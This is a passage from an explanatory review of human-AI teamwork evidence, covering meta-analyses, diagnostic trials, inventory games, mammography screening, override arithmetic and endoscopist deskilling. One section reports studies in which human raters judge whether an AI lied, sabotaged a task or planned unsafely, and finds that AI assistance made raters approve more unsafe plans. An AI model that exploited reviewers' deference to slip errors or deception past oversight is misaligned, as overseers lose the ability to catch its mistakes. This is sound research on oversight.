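Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and showing them an explanation of its answer. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval from −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to support a conclusion.

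### The same average with generative AI

The AI systems in these experiments are now old. The search ended only months after ChatGPT became public, and most of the systems were not generative. A modern language model can discuss a case and answer questions about it, which might make it a better partner.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI. They built a system in which AI agents find the papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Excluding experiments with unusual results reduced this second difference to 0.20.

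These figures don't show that teams have become worse since 2023, because the intervals overlap and the experiments differ. There is also much less evidence on synergy than the total suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most of the other experiments don't show whether the person improved the AI's results or made them worse.

The automated method could introduce its own errors. A checking agent from a different developer agreed with 90% of a sample of decisions on abstracts and 83% of decisions on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. *AutoAnalysis* acknowledges that models from different developers may still make similar mistakes.

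In the new data, teams did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and other features of those experiments may explain it. Even if dividing the work caused the difference, that may not help reviewers much, since a reviewer usually works through the same parts of the task as the AI.

### Whether participants had a chance to learn

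In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (revised August 2026), Berger and colleagues blame these averages partly on participants' lack of opportunity to learn. They report that the typical study among the 74 papers in the 2024 review had one session and no practice cases, and that the median number of cases was 30. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants outcome feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

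Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without feedback. Each 95% credible interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true average, given their statistical model's assumptions.

| What participants received | Effect sizes | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
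| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The results for explanations fit the argument that people need feedback to learn which explanations to trust. Explanations may help people who get feedback and harm those who don't, which could be why explanations made no difference on average in the 2024 review.

However, the intervals around both positive averages include zero, so teams with feedback may not have beaten their better member. The evidence that feedback makes a difference is also weak across all the studies, where the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't. The evidence is strong among studies with explanations, where the data are 21 times as likely if feedback matters, but only 24 effect sizes in that comparison came from people who received both explanations and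 feedback.

Because no study varied feedback experimentally, other differences between the studies could explain these results. Berger and colleagues ran 12 further analyses, each accounting for one other feature of the studies, and the effects kept the same direction each time. That is reassuring, but with so few studies it can't rule out a combination of differences, or one that nobody recorded.

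The averages could also understate what people learned, because most studies combined early and late cases. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had useful information about its accuracy.

Learning to follow the AI can't produce synergy by itself, though. A person who always accepts the AI's answer gets the AI's results, so C, the team's lead over its better member, is zero. To outperform a stronger AI, people also have to recognise some of its errors.

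### Experiments in which teams beat both members

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a human-AI team that did better than either the human or the AI alone. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they managed the stock of one product at a time. In each period they decided how many units to order, earned money on sales and paid to store unsold units. Their score was their profit as a share of what they would have earned by meeting all demand with no leftover stock.

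Participants played up to three games with different products, each under a different arrangement. In every game, a standard algorithm recommended an order quantity. Baek and colleagues also ran the algorithm and the language model without people.

| Who set the order | Information or guidance received | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | None from people or the language model | 0.376 |
| Person | Algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
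| Language model | Algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model | Algorithm's recommendation, plus optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person | Recommendations from both, plus the language model's reasons | 0.534 |

People who saw both recommendations did best. Baek and colleagues calculated that they scored 10.2% higher than either people without the language model or the language model alone, whichever did better.

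Nobody in the experiment worked unaided, so the "human alone" baseline is a person with the algorithm's advice. That is a realistic comparison for companies that already use such software. But the algorithm did poorly by itself, and its advice may have lowered people's scores. If unaided people would have scored well above 0.482, the true gain from teamwork was smaller than the measured gain.

Human-AI teams can also beat both baselines on average even when no team beats the better of its own two members. Suppose an AI scores 50, half of the people score 40 alone, and the other half score 60, so people alone also average 50. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the teams average 55. C is +5, but each team has only matched its better member. The same problem can affect any experiment that compares group averages.

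Baek and colleagues estimated how much individuals gained over the higher of their own score and the AI's. The average gain was 0.048 for one product, 0.022 for another and −0.012 for a blazer, where the AI did well alone. Only the 0.048 gain was clearly different from zero.

They also worked out the smallest share of people who could have gained:

share who gained ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t)

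F_a(t) is the share of people whose benchmark, the higher of their own score and the AI's, is at most t. F_b(t) is the share of people who score at most t when working with the AI. If 70% of people have a benchmark of 0.5 or less, but only 40% score 0.5 or less with the AI, then at least 30% must have exceeded their benchmark.

For the three products, the estimated minimum ranged from 30% to 60%. These estimates are probably too high, because the experiment's 187 games were split across nine combinations of product and arrangement, or about 20 for each. In groups that small, the largest gap between the two shares will usually be above zero by chance, even if the AI makes no difference.

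The order records suggest that people helped by changing their orders after sudden jumps in demand and by allowing for the seasons when ordering the blazer. For one product, some shipments never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock on its way. When the language model failed to detect this, as it sometimes did, people ordered more than it recommended.

The most successful arrangement resembles the gate form of oversight, since a person had to enter each order before it went out. When the language model made the decisions and a person gave it guidance every four periods, the score was significantly lower, and slightly below what the model scored without guidance. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could change this result.

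Conversation may also help human-AI teams perform better. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a language model. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, so teams with either model did better than the person or the model alone.

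People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. But a conversation gives the AI several chances to reconsider, and some of the gain may come from those extra attempts. A tougher comparison would let the AI check and revise its answers on its own before scoring.

Riedl and Weidmann got a very different result when they analysed an older set of experiments, in which 1,621 people saw fixed AI advice with an explanation and couldn't reply to it. These teams also did better on average than either the person or the AI alone, but almost all of their gains came from accepting the AI's advice when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. For logical reasoning questions, the teams' advantage over their better member did not generalise beyond the questions in the experiment.

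Most reviewing is more like receiving fixed advice than having a conversation, because a reviewer usually receives a finished answer. The older results suggest that a team using fixed advice can perform well on average and still fail on the cases where an organisation most needs a reviewer.

The conversation data also suggest that working well with AI is partly a separate ability from working well alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in this ability can't be predicted from how well people do alone. If reviewing is similar, the best unaided performers won't always make the best reviewers.

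### Physicians with language models

Physicians have had less success. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the GPT-4 study that Emanuel and colleagues cite in their case for autonomous AI. The researchers gave 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six cases based on real patients, and randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could also use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites.

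Graders scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis without knowing which group a physician was in. Physicians had to name three possible diagnoses, list the evidence for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the trial did not even establish augmentation. When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%, so C was −16.

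Some features of the trial favoured GPT-4. The researchers had refined the model's instructions beforehand, while 29 of the 50 physicians used language models less than once a month or had never used one. Blank answers earned no points, so a model that fills in every field may score well even if its final diagnosis is no better. Clinicians had also collected and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of a physician's work. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that AI should diagnose patients without a physician's oversight.

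*From Tool to Teammate* (2026) reports a trial in which Everett and colleagues tried to close the gap with a version of GPT-4 they had customised for collaboration. Physicians scored 85% or 82% with it, depending on how they worked with it, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Better design seems to have helped the physicians considerably, but they still didn't beat the AI alone.

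In a trial with GPT-5, doctors using the AI fell even further short of the AI alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. Participants without AI included the correct diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

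Participants in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could change their answer. In 178 cases, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Participants corrected only 85 of these answers. GPT-5's suggestion led a participant to change a right answer to a wrong one only once. The team therefore fell short of GPT-5 mainly because people kept their wrong answers.

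Before seeing the suggestions, the AI group was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI, perhaps because its members knew help was coming and made less effort. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the benefit better than the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% within the AI group does.

| Trial | Physicians without the AI | AI alone | Physicians with the AI | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
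| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | −16 |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 90% | 85% and 82% | −5 and −8 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | −19.6 |

In these trials the AI led the physicians by 15 to 40 points, and the 2024 review also found losses where the AI was stronger. In the inventory experiment, the person and the language model were almost equal before they worked together. But the teams that conversed with GPT-4o beat an AI that was about 15 points ahead of the people, so a large lead for the AI makes synergy harder but doesn't rule it out. The room for synergy also shrinks as AI becomes more accurate. C can be as high as 23 if an AI is right 77% of the time, but no higher than 2 if it is right 98% of the time.

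*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI outperformed 78% of the 227 radiologists in a study of chest X-rays, but showing the radiologists its results did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave the AI too little weight.

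These results support Emanuel and colleagues' premise that physicians lower the accuracy of a stronger AI, at least on written cases. But the physicians in the three trials used AI to help make a diagnosis. None of the trials measured how well physicians catch errors when reviewing an AI's finished diagnosis before it affects a patient. How well such review works depends on which errors the physician and the AI share, and on whether the physician overrides the AI's correct diagnoses.

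### A better way of working without proof of synergy

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening is some of the strongest evidence that AI can improve experts' work in practice. It followed real patients and was far larger than the experiments with written cases. According to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial compared 53,043 women whose screening used AI with 52,872 whose mammograms two radiologists read without it.

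In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarizes the trial's results. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the researchers also counted cancers that came to light between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths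 from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

These results favour screening with AI, but they can't show synergy because the AI didn't decide by itself in any group which women needed further tests. Suppose the AI alone had also correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. If it had caught 75% of cancers, the team's 80.5% would have been synergy. If it had caught 85%, adding radiologists would have lowered the detection rate, even though the team still did better than two radiologists without AI.

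## When human corrections add accuracy and when they remove it

In most of these experiments, teams were less accurate than a stronger AI working alone, even though people caught some of its mistakes. This can happen when reviewers change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. As the AI improves, reviewers have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

### The arithmetic of overrides

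Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

change in accuracy = c × (1 − a) − w × a

A reviewer who corrects 40% of an AI's errors and overturns 3% of its correct answers would improve the results of an AI that is 80% accurate but worsen those of one that is 95% accurate. In 1,000 cases, the first AI makes 200 errors. The reviewer would fix 80 of them and spoil 24 of the 800 correct answers, a net gain of 56 cases, or 5.6 percentage points. The second AI makes 50 errors. The reviewer would fix 20 of them but spoil an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct answers, lowering accuracy by 0.85 points.

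| AI accuracy | Errors fixed per 1,000 cases | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Change in accuracy (points) | Highest tolerable w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | +5.6 | 10% |
| 90% | 40 | 27 | +1.3 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | −0.85 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | −2.57 | 0.4% |

The last column gives the rate of wrong overrides at which gains and losses cancel out, which is c × (1 − a) / a. A reviewer checking an 80% accurate AI can overturn one in 10 of its correct answers and still break even. With a 99% accurate AI, the limit is about one in 250. The reviewer in the example, who leaves 97% of the AI's correct answers alone, no longer improves accuracy once the AI is more than 93% accurate.

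In practice, both rates will change as the AI improves. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and people may pay less attention when errors are rare, so c may fall. Reviewers who learn that the AI is usually right may also override it less often, which lowers w. But they will also fix fewer errors unless they can tell good overrides from bad ones.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious. With the 95% accurate AI, the review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrong override. With the 99% accurate AI, a missed error would have to do more than seven times as much harm. That is plausible in some jobs. For example, a bank can release a wrongly blocked payment the next day, but it may never recover money sent to a thief.

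An organisation can find out whether its reviewers raise accuracy by checking a sample of their overrides. If more overrides corrected a wrong answer than spoiled a right one, the reviewers are helping. In the example, 77% of overrides are corrections when the AI is 80% accurate, but only 41% are when it is 95% accurate. The check takes little work because overrides are usually a small share of cases. However, it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed, and it requires someone who can establish the right answer.

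### How chess programs outgrew their human partners

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but for years afterwards people working with computers could still beat computers alone. Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Human-computer teams dominated even the strongest machines. The winners, two American amateurs using three computers, beat grandmasters who also had computers.

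Kasparov attributes the amateurs' success to their skill at using and questioning their computers. By getting the machines to look deeply into positions, they made up for understanding chess less well than the grandmasters.

Chess programs have since become much stronger, and by the 2020s the best were rated more than 600 points above any human player. The ratings come from separate lists, so the comparison is rough, but such a gap normally means that the weaker side scores about 3%. A person who wrongly rejects 3% of a program's good moves will do so about once in a 40-move game. Overriding the program can still improve play if it makes several mistakes per game that the person can fix, but not if it makes almost none.

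In correspondence chess, players can spend days on a move and are allowed to consult chess programs. Nearly all games at the top level now end in draws, which suggests that players rarely improve on the programs' moves enough to win. The draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, since perfect play by both sides may lead to a draw anyway.

### Where people and AI make different mistakes

If a reviewer overrides the AI whenever they disagree, the team is exactly as accurate as the reviewer alone. The team can be more accurate than both the reviewer and the AI only if there are cases that only the reviewer gets right, and some way to tell them from the cases that only the AI gets right.

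Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how many such cases there are. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, most of them closely related to overseeing AI. Some asked whether an AI had lied or secretly sabotaged a task, and others whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a factual claim was right. They recruited 416 paid raters through the website Prolific. At least three raters answered each question, and the most common answer became the committee's answer.

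The committees were right 62.5% of the time without help, and Anthropic's Sonnet model alone was right 65.3% of the time. The scores are close, but the committees and the model often failed on different questions.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the "opportunity", because choosing the committee's answer on those questions would correct the AI. They call the 15.5% the "risk", because choosing the committee's answer there would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Always choosing the committee's answer would therefore make accuracy 2.8 percentage points lower than the AI's alone.

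A perfect rule would choose the right answer whenever either side had it, so it would be right on 49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5 = 78.0% of the questions. No method that picks one of the two answers can do better. The perfect rule's gain over the better side is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which here is 12.7 points.

If the committee and the AI had made their mistakes independently, the committee would have been right and the AI wrong on about 22% of the questions. The actual figure was 12.7%, because questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. Shi and colleagues found that errors were more correlated between two AI models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60), than between people and a model (0.41), on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The ceiling was also lower for the two models together (74.9%) than for a model and a committee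 on the same questions (78.1% to 79.1%). This supports the argument that a person can catch errors that AI systems share, even if the person is no more accurate than they are.

12.7 points is more than most organisations could hope for. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which AI often fails, with a screening limit of 70% accuracy. The possible gain can never exceed the AI's error rate, so it shrinks as the AI improves. The figure also depends on a committee, but many workplaces have one reviewer per case.

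The ceiling also counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would correctly answer about half of the questions the AI gets wrong. Pairing a coin with an AI that is right 65.3% of the time would therefore give a ceiling of about 83%, higher than the ceiling with the committee. No rule could reach that ceiling, because no one can tell from a question when the coin will be right. The opportunity is useful only to the extent that people's correct answers follow a pattern that a rule, or the people themselves, can recognise.

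There is some evidence that whether people or the AI answer correctly depends on the type of question. In Shi and colleagues' data, only people got a relatively large share of the deception questions right, while only the AI got a large share of the bias and fairness questions right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found differences within deception too. On one dataset, people noticed attempts at social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats. On another, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI spotted sabotage hidden among routine operations.

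### With AI help, people repeated more of its errors

Shi and colleagues also had raters answer the questions with one of two kinds of AI help. In Top-N, Sonnet supplied up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The raters saw the answers in random order and weren't told how confident the model was. In iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split the question into smaller parts, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

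The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with subtask delegation. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Top-N. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtask delegation. On questions that the models got right, the committees improved by 7.3 and 11.5 points.

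Combining these figures gives the share of all questions on which only one side was right.

| Committee and AI | Only the committee right | Only the AI right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 12.7% | 15.5% | 78.0% |
| Top-N, compared with Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 72.4% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 13.2% | 14.2% | 76.6% |
| Subtask delegation, compared with Gemini | 8.0% | 6.9% | 71.4% |

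With subtask delegation, the committees were about one point more accurate than Gemini alone, because they contradicted far fewer of its correct answers. The usual measure would count this as a small synergy. But the committees also corrected fewer of Gemini's errors, and the ceiling fell by about five points. An organisation that judged delegation only by overall accuracy would miss this loss of independent judgement.

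That loss is serious if the errors are dangerous. Raters without AI help judged unsafe detailed plans correctly 89.7% of the time. This fell to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation, so raters with AI help approved more unsafe plans, although their accuracy on safe plans rose.

The comparisons between groups are observational, as Shi and colleagues point out, so they don't prove that the help caused the changes. The raters who got help may have differed from those who didn't. But if they had been weaker raters, they would probably have done worse on all kinds of questions. Instead, they did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right, as one would expect if they were adopting its answers.

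The raters' choices support the same conclusion. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one in a dataset about lying AI, and 16% in a dataset of conversations that tests emotional intelligence. Choosing from the list at random would have found it at least a third of the time. The raters didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so perhaps it gave more persuasive reasons for that one.

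Subtask delegation also didn't work as intended. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. People were supposed to contribute what the AI didn't know, but they mostly reviewed what it had written.

Some of the loss in accuracy came from poor assistants. On one set of factual questions, Top-N lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant couldn't search the web, while the Sonnet model used for comparison could. On a dataset about when it is fair to treat groups differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. So the effect depends heavily on whether the AI knows the subject.

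Xu and colleagues tested similar help earlier in 2026, showing people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions where the model's confidence was low. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Nearly all of the reliable improvement was on questions the model got right, where people gained 17.4 points. The 5.3-point gain on questions it got wrong could be due to chance. Neither study found that this kind of help made people clearly better at catching the AI's errors, but only Shi and colleagues found that it made them worse.

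Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into parts. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages but didn't help with detecting deception. For example, when the question was whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening. None were about the AI's behaviour, so people had no chance to provide the judgement they were there for.

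### Why confidence does not find the errors

Organisations could instead collect people's answers without AI help and use a routing rule to decide whose answer counts. Most such rules depend on confidence. One uses the AI's answer unless the AI's confidence is below a threshold, and then uses the person's. Another uses the answer of whichever is more confident, the person or the AI.

Shi and colleagues tried rules like these in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. On average, accuracy was 0.3 points lower than if they had used the human or the AI, whichever was more accurate, for every question. Even that result overstates how well the rules worked, because for each combination they counted whichever rule had done best on the test questions. Some combinations improved accuracy, but most gains were far below the roughly 12.7 points available.

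Xu and colleagues found almost the same thing under different conditions. More than 420 people took part, and their majority answers were right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would give an accuracy of about 78%. The best rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four of the 952 test questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a real gain that small.

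The AI was 19 points more accurate than the people in Xu and colleagues' study and almost equal to them in Shi and colleagues' study, but routing helped little in either. Similar accuracy therefore isn't enough to produce synergy, because someone still has to know which answer to use. Teams in earlier experiments did, however, do better when the AI's lead was smaller or when people were ahead.

Making an AI's confidence better calibrated is a common proposal, but it does not necessarily help people find the AI's errors. An AI is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. An AI that gets 65 of 100 questions right and reports 65% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help people tell which 35 answers are wrong.

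Routing needs confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Sonnet scored 0.73, Gemini 0.68, and agreement among the human raters 0.64. Lowering all of a model's confidence figures can improve its calibration, but the answers stay ranked in the same order, so the wrong ones are no easier to pick out. The adjustment is still useful for putting the AI's confidence and a person's on the same scale.

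On the three deception datasets that Xu and colleagues used, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet people had the most to offer on two of those datasets, because their errors there differed most from the AI's. A rule that sends people only the cases where the AI is uncertain will miss any case where the AI is confidently wrong about whether another AI is lying.

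Sending the AI's low-confidence cases to people improves accuracy only if people do better than the AI on those cases. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, but people without help were right only 28.4% of the time, so sending all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. Improvement was still possible, since a perfect rule would have reached at least 53%. When Xu and colleagues analysed each person's answers separately, combining them with the AI's was more accurate on these questions than using either alone, but with majority votes the advantage was not statistically significant.

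Another method is to give each answer a weight instead of choosing one source. For yes-or-no questions and independent judges, the best weight is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the judge is right, and ln is the natural logarithm. An AI that is 80% likely to be right gets a weight of 1.39, and a person who is 65% likely to be right gets 0.62. Two people who agree have a combined weight of 1.24, which is less than the AI's, but three have 1.86 and outweigh it. With only one person and one AI, weighting always picks the more confident side's answer, just as the simpler rule does.

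The weights are only as accurate as the probabilities they are based on, and the answers of people who share a misconception aren't independent. Shi and colleagues' statistical model, which took both sides' confidence into account, did not consistently beat taking the more confident answer. They also tried to predict errors from the internal workings of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, without consistent gains. A rule based on the content of each question found more of the cases that people got right but also overrode more correct AI answers, which is the same trade-off that human reviewers face.

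AI help can also distort the confidence that routing depends on. Raters who used subtask delegation reported higher confidence, so the routing rule chose their answers more often. The combined result was 0.5 points less accurate than with unaided raters, although the interval for this difference (−1.7 to 0.6) includes zero.

Results have been better in fact-checking, a narrower task. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Jain and colleagues achieved synergy there by combining routing with help aimed at the cases where people needed it. Shi and colleagues report that people in that work relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its verdict. Both of the 2026 studies also used members of the public, and experts might recognise more of the AI's errors. A working scientist, for example, might be able to correct an AI on graduate-level science,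 which few lay raters can do.

### Judging proposals for safety research

Experts still outperform AI on some tasks, so a team can gain accuracy without a clever routing rule. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can judge proposals for AI safety research, which matters because developers may want AI to do more of that research. Models were given 92 pairs of AI-written proposals and had to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time.

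Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Agreement was 53% before the discussions, and 68% afterwards among preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Some early disagreements had simple causes, such as someone misreading a proposal.

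The comparison favours people because the answer key consists of researchers' preferences. If researchers share a mistaken view about which ideas will work, an AI that recognises the mistake will score worse than a person who shares it. The test therefore measures agreement with experts, and nobody has yet shown that the proposals they preferred lead to better research. The sample is also small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Fable 5's 60% is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, though it is still well below 77%.

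Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI therefore doesn't guarantee progress on this kind of judgement. If these figures are right, a laboratory that wanted decisions its experienced researchers would endorse could gain about 17 points by always using a researcher's choice instead of Fable 5's.

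## What working with AI does to experienced professionals' skill

Researchers will keep that 17-point advantage only as long as they keep the judgement behind it. The most direct evidence on whether experts keep a skill while AI does part of the work comes from colonoscopy. A specialist called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel, then slowly draws it back out while looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The endoscopist still steers the camera and decides what to remove, so the AI is assisting with a task rather than producing finished work for the endoscopist to oversee.

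### Detection fell within three months in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that installed AI at the end of 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The AI then came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The study excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre, while people got used to the software, and compared the adenoma detection rate in the next three months with the rate in the three months before AI.

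| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval −10.5 to −1.6), or about a fifth. Endoscopists with higher detection rates prevent more cancer, so a real fall of this size would matter to patients. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after.

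Patients in the later period had a median age of 59, compared with 62 in the earlier one, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The later group also included more men, who tend to have more. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 points for age alone to cause a six-point fall. A three-year change in the median is far too small for that. Adjusting for age and sex left the estimated effect almost unchanged.

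Differences that nobody recorded are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, up from 795 in the first. If the extra patients were less likely to have adenomas, the rate would fall even with no change in the doctors' skill. The reason for referral is unknown for 37% of the unaided procedures, so adjusting for it can't rule this out.

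Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. The time they spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera could help test this, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap. Zhou also finds it unclear whether all the patients examined without AI in the second period were randomly assigned to that group.

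The results with the AI on are another reason for doubt. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, detection with the AI on should have risen from 28.4% to about 34%, but it was 25.3%. Detection was therefore about a quarter below the expected rate with the AI on, and about a fifth below it with the AI off. A change in patients or workload would produce this pattern, because it would affect detection whether the AI was on or off. Deskilling could produce it too, if doctors also searched less carefully when the AI was on.

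The size of the fall also varied a lot between centres.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain the large falls at the centres that started highest, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. This can't easily explain why the combined rate for the four centres fell, because they weren't selected for having high rates that autumn. But the overall result depends heavily on Centre 3. Without it, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the confidence interval for that difference (−9.5 to 0.6) includes zero.

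Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori have since been more cautious, writing in their reply to published letters that the study was designed to generate hypotheses and that trials must now determine whether the effect is genuine. Their caution seems right, because AI may have caused some of the fall, but the study can't show how much.

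### Lost skill or less effort

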